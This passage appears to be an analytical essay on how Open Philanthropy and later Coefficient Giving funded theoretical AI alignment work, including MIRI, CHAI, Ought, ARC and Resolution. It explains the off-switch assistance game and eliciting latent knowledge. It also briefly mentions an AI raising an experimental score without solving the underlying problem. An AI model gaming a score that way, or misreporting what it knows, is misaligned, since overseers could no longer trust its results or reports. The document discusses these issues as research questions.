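Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a list of awards from the call, so outsiders cannot count how many went to each area. The most clearly theoretical grant from around that time went to the University of Texas at Austin in May 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*, it provided $1.65 million over three years for research led by Scott Aaronson on AI safety and computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. The date fits the call, which stopped taking ordinary applications in April, but the grant's description does not mention the call.

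Theory attracted much more money in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant to date. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, heads Resolution. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, came from Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments on real networks. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the total depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

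An initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was approved even faster, 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026, and the institute will encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Hemmadi (2026) reported that it aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI. It will bypass academic peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

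A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation wanted decisions made closer to the staff who knew most about each project, as Karnofsky had hoped in 2016. Coefficient Giving did not say whether the $160 million went through this shorter process or whether outside researchers assessed Resolution's plans. Staff time was still the main limit on its work.

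### Whether AI's progress in mathematics changed the funder's view

Resolution argues that AI progress has changed the case for theory. It thinks the best AI systems can now make real theoretical progress, so a well-funded group can automate much of the work. Theory also suits automation because researchers have more ways to check whether a result is correct, while an AI that only has to improve an experimental score may find a way to raise it without solving the problem. In its launch announcement, Resolution wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue. Tsimerman saw AI's theoretical progress first-hand in May 2026, when an OpenAI model made a crucial finding on a geometry problem he had tried to solve.

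Coefficient Giving has not publicly adopted this argument. It said it was giving more, and faster, because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and other donors will probably soon bring much more money to the field. As evidence of AI's progress, it cited coding agents, AI companies' revenue and its leader's daily use of AI, but not mathematics. The 2025 footnote about AI assistants shows that the team had considered automating theory before either grant. The grants are consistent with that idea, but don't show that it was the reason for them.

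The size of the Resolution grant is also weaker evidence of new enthusiasm for theory than it seems, because Coefficient Giving's spending in this area was growing quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and the whole Resolution grant would be at most 16% of that. Redwood Research, which is best known for experiments, also received more than $70 million over two years.

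Neither grant shows that the funder changed its mind about agent foundations. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute both want mathematics that applies to the AI systems companies are building now, much as the funder did in its 2025 guide. The dagger on the nature of agency is still the organisation's most recent detailed public statement on that subject.

Less experienced people may help write a future call for proposals. MATS fellows who join Coefficient Giving's technical team can help investigate grants, and may also write a section of a call under a mentor's guidance. MATS says writing a section usually involves a long literature review and asking many outside people for their opinions.

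## Whether competing theories were judged by the same criteria

In August 2016, the month in which MIRI received $500,000, Open Philanthropy also recommended $5,555,550 for the new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. This was 11 times as much money, spread over five years instead of one. CHAI would study how machines can learn what people want, and some of its theory was as idealised as MIRI's. Yet Open Philanthropy did not mention any review of the centre's papers in its explanation of the grant.

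Open Philanthropy later funded two other organisations with partly theoretical plans, Ought from 2018 and ARC from 2022. It does not seem to have published a decision to reject a theoretical agenda outright, so a comparison with MIRI can only cover agendas that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund.

### Assistance games at CHAI

Stuart Russell directs CHAI. Conn (2016) reports in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the centre would train AI systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. Russell and his colleagues describe this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share an aim that only the person knows. The machine has to learn it from what the person says and does.

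Suppose a gardening robot is about to cut down a tree. Based on what it has seen, it estimates a 60% chance that its owner would gain 10 points from this and a 40% chance that the owner would lose 10. Going ahead has an expected result of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and switching itself off gives 0. If the robot instead announces its plan and leaves the off switch within reach, an owner who knows what they want will stop it only if cutting the tree would be a loss. The expected result is then 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

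The argument still holds if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability *p*, leaving the decision to them is worth 6 − 10*p* points, which is better than going ahead as long as *p* is below 0.4. But a robot that is already certain gains nothing by asking, and it may be certain of something false if it never considered the true preference.

Yudkowsky had used an off switch in 2016 as his example of a problem that is much harder than it looks. The assistance game is one possible answer. Its robot is an ideal reasoner with exact probabilities, much like the agents in MIRI's work, and the game does not involve neural networks.

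Open Philanthropy's published case for funding the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was mostly about people. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), it expected CHAI to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into the field, and to let those already there spend more time on it. It also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to help establish AI safety as a normal part of AI research. Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and had the impression that the successful philanthropists very often paid for new academic centres.

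Open Philanthropy also valued Russell himself, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks that concerned it most. Russell had some other funding, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding.

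Open Philanthropy listed topics that CHAI might study, including learning preferences from text and video, the effect of computational limits and human inconsistency on what people value, and whether values stay stable over a long time. The last two are close to MIRI's interest in reasoners that cannot compute everything and in machines that rewrite themselves. But Open Philanthropy did not say how much progress Russell's group had made on any of these topics, or how likely solving them was to make AI safer.

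Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. The forecast was not a condition for renewal and did not mention any research result.

CHAI received a much larger renewal in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Beckstead investigated it, and the published reason was that a larger, multi-year commitment would let CHAI expand its research and train more students. Open Philanthropy did not report whether the 2016 forecast had come true. It also supported CHAI indirectly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university research groups. Dewey investigated a $705,000 grant that paid partly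 for machine learning researchers, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* describes another $500,000 for interns.

### Factored cognition at Ought

Ought wanted to find out how far thinking could be split into smaller tasks, an approach called factored cognition. For example, a customer who wants to know whether a 200-page contract ever lets a supplier raise its prices without notice could have 200 people each read one page and report anything about prices or notice. Others could then compare the reports.

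Small pieces can lose their context. If page 3 defines "adjustment" as a price rise, the person reading page 150 may not realise that a clause about adjustments matters unless someone has thought to ask about definitions first. Errors also add up. If each of 200 readers is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only about 13%. If three people read each page and the majority decides, the chance rises to about 94%, as long as their mistakes are independent.

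The hope for alignment is that people could train an AI on answers they had assembled from steps small enough to check, use that AI to help with harder questions, and repeat the process. This repeated step is called amplification. Most of the idea came from Christiano, and it is a version of the learning from human reasoning that Dewey had preferred to HRAD in 2017.

Dewey investigated the first grant to Ought in May 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* justifies the grant on the grounds that Open Philanthropy considered this kind of research important and neglected, and that Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, seemed ready to change his plans if problems appeared. It also cites small signs that Ought was well run, such as its connection with a Stanford professor and its place in a programme for start-ups.

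The remaining reason was that Christiano was excited by the plan and, as Open Philanthropy put it, "we trust his judgement". This is direct evidence that, in Ought's case, a technical advisor's opinion helped a project based on his own ideas. Christiano was also giving Ought a grant himself, which suggests that his enthusiasm was sincere but doesn't make it independent. Open Philanthropy disclosed both facts.

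Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic publications from Ought and would have treated them as a bonus. Dewey and a technical advisor planned to speak to Stuhlmüller once a year and ask how hiring, research, software and testing were going, whether plans had changed, and whether other researchers were building on the work. Dewey expected to lean strongly towards renewal if Open Philanthropy and its technical advisors found the progress impressive. He gave less weight to other measures of success.

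### Hidden knowledge and rough arguments at ARC

ARC's best-known early research problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it has worked out. For example, an AI that looks after a pharmacy's vaccine freezer learns to predict the temperature display's reading. One night the display jams at −20°C while the freezer warms, and the AI's internal calculations reflect the warming. The pharmacist asks whether the vaccines are still good.

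The AI may have learned to answer from its own calculations, or to give the answer a pharmacist would give after looking at the display. Both habits earn full marks in training if people only mark cases where the display works. ARC wanted a training method that would reliably produce the first habit. Its researchers looked for one mainly by proposing methods on paper and trying to imagine a network that would defeat each one.

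ARC later worked on heuristic arguments, which estimate something without proving it. Suppose a bank's neural network skips its fraud checks only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one payment in 1,000. Without more information, a reasonable estimate is that the network skips the checks for one payment in a million. Then someone notices that both signals depend on the same box in the payment form, so the second is on half the time when the first is on. The estimate rises to one in 2,000. ARC wants a formal account of which such arguments are good and how a new one should change the estimate.

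This is closer to MIRI's work on logical uncertainty than anything at CHAI or Ought. It led to the research on rare failures that Open Philanthropy marked with a star in 2025.

Neither idea appears in Open Philanthropy's explanations of its two grants to ARC in 2022. For the first, Open Philanthropy wrote that ARC was developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and that would also work for future machine learning systems. It gave almost the same reason for the second. The person responsible may therefore have been persuaded by the theory, by Christiano's reputation, or by other work at ARC.

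| Grant | Amount | Investigator | Main published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | Not published | Building the field; Russell's focus and reputation |
| CHAI, November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | Dewey | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| CHAI, January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years, as revised in 2024 | Beckstead | More research and student training |
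| Ought, May 2018 | $525,000 | Dewey | Important, neglected research; trust in Christiano |
| Ought, November 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | Dewey | Relevance to alignment |
| Ought, January 2020 | $1,593,333 | The committee | Earlier reasons; the committee's combined judgment |
| ARC, March 2022 | $265,000 | Not published | Strategies that industry could adopt today |
| ARC, later in 2022 | $1,250,000 over two years | Not published | Techniques for existing and future systems |

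The date of the small CHAI grant comes from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The amount of Ought's last grant is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* has the figure in the table, while Good Ventures' page of the same title has $1,333,333. One figure may predate an increase. Open Philanthropy did not publish a specific reservation about any of these eight grants.

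### Five questions for four agendas

The comparison below uses questions from the 2016 review of MIRI. The answers for the other three come from the explanations of their first grants.

| Question | MIRI, 2016 | CHAI, 2016 | Ought, 2018 | ARC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the obstacle shown to be real? | Advisors were asked, and most doubted that it was crucial | Not published | Called important, without an argument | Not published |
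| Did results address it? | Relatively limited progress | Not published | Not published; progress to be checked later | Not published |
| Was the research compared with alternatives? | Yes, unfavourably | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Did it have to apply to deep learning? | Doubts about this counted heavily against it | Not published | Not published, though the plan used machine learning | Use in existing machine learning systems was the stated attraction |
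| Did outsiders review the papers? | Eight external reviewers | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Dewey wrote in his 2017 post that the technical advisors had consistently found value specification (how to tell a machine what people want) and corrigibility more promising than HRAD. CHAI studied both subjects, so the advisors had compared its kind of research with MIRI's and found CHAI's more promising. However, Dewey wrote this a year after the grant and did not give the advisors' reasons.

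The evidence of a comparison is better for Ought. A year before Dewey recommended Ought's first grant, he had compared learning from human reasoning with HRAD and preferred the former, on arguments he admitted were loose. But he held the two agendas to different standards of proof. MIRI had to show results that impressed people, which it had not done after many years, while Ought, which was new, had to show a promising plan.

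No comparable evidence has turned up for ARC. It received its first grant while Karnofsky and Bergal shared the technical programme, so one of them probably handled the grant, but neither seems to have published an assessment of ARC's theory.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The size of the grants can't explain why MIRI's papers received more published scrutiny than CHAI's work. CHAI's first grant was much larger than even the $3 million that Open Philanthropy decided not to give MIRI in 2016, so if the largest grants received the most published scrutiny, CHAI would have the long review.

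A change in beliefs about how people would build AI doesn't explain it either, at least for CHAI, because the two grants came in the same month. It may explain some of the language used about ARC, since by 2022 Open Philanthropy was explicitly looking for work on deep learning. ARC's theory was far from anything industry could adopt, but it was at least about trained networks.

Open Philanthropy said it wrote about the grant at length because MIRI's work was unusually hard to assess, as others had also found, and because it expected donors to want a frank assessment. These reasons also explain some of the extra checking. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's staff had put several times as much effort into the process as charities normally did when GiveWell paid them to take part in a review.

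Other academics had been judging Russell's work for decades, so a funder could rely on their opinion without commissioning its own. This is a sensible way to save time, but it extends trust earned in one subject to another. Russell's successful textbook shows that he understood AI very well, but not that an assistance game would make a powerful machine safe. MIRI had to defend that sort of claim paper by paper.

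Field-building explains more of the decision about CHAI than any judgment of its theory does. A centre that trained students could be valuable even if assistance games produced nothing useful, since the students could work on something else. MIRI also received some credit for bringing people into the field, though Dewey thought HRAD was much less useful for this. He also thought research had to be among the most promising available to build the field well, so the research still had to be judged. Field-building can't explain the grant to Ought, as it was not one of the four reasons for that grant.

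Differences between the agendas could justify some of the gap. The consequences of leaving CHAI's or ARC's problem unsolved are easy to describe, such as a robot cutting down the wrong tree or a pharmacist giving out spoiled vaccines. Soares explained that MIRI's researchers mostly started from a theoretical design problem rather than an imagined disaster. They tried to work out how to build a safe machine, perhaps with a computer the size of Jupiter, and studied whatever they still could not do.

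One advisor who read *Inductive Coherence* raised a closely related doubt and thought the result was more about the reasoner's strength than about safety. The paper is about a reasoner that eventually takes advantage of certain patterns, but a machine that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. That is a fair reason to rate the paper below research on off switches, though it doesn't show whether that research was any good.

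Some of MIRI's reviewers also asked for things an idealised theory could hardly provide. One complained that the method in *Inductive Coherence* searches through all possible proofs and would take far too long to run. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer, so he counted even an extremely slow method as progress. Solving a realistic assistance game exactly would also take far too long, but Open Philanthropy did not mention this when it explained its grants to CHAI.

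### The argument over a double standard

Dai came closest to accusing Open Philanthropy of a double standard. In the 2017 discussion of Dewey's post, he complained that the four advisors shared a background, then compared the MIRI grant with the $30 million for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted equally involved people who were likely to be critical of the OpenAI grant, such as HRAD researchers. Dai thought this looked bad for a funder trying to avoid its own blind spots.

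Speaking only for themselves, the participant who answered was critical of deep learning but thought the OpenAI grant was a good idea. They agreed that the public explanation for the grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy and that people were right to demand better. They were unsure that appointing HRAD researchers as advisors was the solution, and said Open Philanthropy regularly consulted MIRI's staff, though perhaps not about OpenAI.

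Dai's complaint fits the Ought grant even better, because that grant backed a particular theory. Dai had already warned that few people had written down their objections to Christiano's approach. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave its trust in Christiano as a reason to fund Ought, and did not mention asking anyone who expected the approach to fail. It had easily found such people in 2017, since MIRI's leaders thought Christiano's approach obviously could not work.

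Another dispute was about what the 2016 reviewers had measured. One reader thought the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was unfair because it seemed to judge how impressive MIRI's theorems were, while the reader cared more about whether MIRI was building a useful theory. One of the advisors who had reviewed the papers replied that other reviewers cared about that too, citing the outside reviewer who had questioned the definitions in *Inductive Coherence*.

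The reader conceded the point. The remaining disagreement was about what to do when a group cannot explain why its work is valuable. The reader was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and thought Open Philanthropy had taken the failure as a sign that there might not be much to explain. The review's questions were suitable for judging a theory and MIRI had a chance to answer them, which is a better defence of the review than its length. But it does not explain why nobody published answers to the same questions about CHAI.

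The size of its grants is probably the best evidence that Open Philanthropy was not simply prejudiced against MIRI. Despite the unfavourable review, it recommended $14.6 million in general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020. That is more than three times what Ought and ARC together received from the grants in the table, and not far below the $17.7 million that went directly to CHAI. MIRI's last grant came to about $3.9 million a year, compared with about $2.4 million a year for CHAI's renewal a year later.

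In 2020, the committee set the grants to both MIRI and Ought, which is the only documented case of the same people judging two of these agendas at about the same time. MIRI received nearly five times as much as Ought, even though its agenda was the one with the bad review. MIRI was also a larger organisation, so the ratio doesn't measure how the committee rated the two theories.

A generous grant does not prove that Open Philanthropy judged MIRI and CHAI by the same standard. In 2016 MIRI received its grant largely because of its history, its influence on other people and the possibility that the reviewers were wrong. CHAI received its grant because of its leader and its expected influence on the field. Open Philanthropy funded both without saying publicly that it was convinced their theories would work, but it published an explanation of why it found the theory unconvincing only for MIRI.

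### A newer grant for several theories at once

Another critic, writing in a public discussion, thought the problem was wider than MIRI. In this critic's view, Open Philanthropy was relying on AI systems to help solve alignment later, while mostly funding experiments that academics could do without understanding the hardest part of alignment. The critic argued that people could not safely ask a system of roughly human ability to solve alignment until they understood the question much better, which would take mathematics and philosophy. The critic had met two people who had more or less burned out because the available jobs were in research they did not expect to matter.

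Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution partly addresses this complaint. Resolution listed both heuristic arguments and agent foundations among the research areas it was excited about, but did not promise to work on all of them. It planned to begin with some, depending on whom it could hire, and to collaborate with other organisations on the rest. The grant may therefore eventually pay for work on agent foundations, but it is not evidence that Coefficient Giving re-examined the subject and liked it.

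Resolution aims, in part, to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method leads to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if developers use enough data and time. It does not expect to prove this for neural networks. It will make assumptions about training that may not strictly hold, and use experiments to bring real training closer to them. The 2016 reviewers were unimpressed by MIRI's theorems about what a reasoner would eventually do, partly because nobody knew how long that would take. Resolution's guarantees could have the same weakness, though it could find out through its planned tests on real networks.

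According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution was established in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, so it could not have been judged on its results. Its founders had strong records, though. Irving had helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Murfet had given up a permanent post in pure mathematics to apply his subject to alignment. Coefficient Giving cited the grant as an example of betting big from the start where it had high conviction, and did not describe any review of the theory.

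The terms of Resolution's grant also differ from MIRI's. Resolution will receive $108 million without meeting the conditions on the rest of its grant, which concern hiring and computing, not research results. Resolution says it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. It also says it thinks no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced systems.

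Irving expects theory to be useful even when it fails. He told Reed (2026) that proof of a fundamental obstacle could rule out an unsafe training method or justify slowing down AI development. In 2016 MIRI had a small negative result of its own, that the methods of its two logical uncertainty papers clashed, but the reviewers had little chance to consider it.
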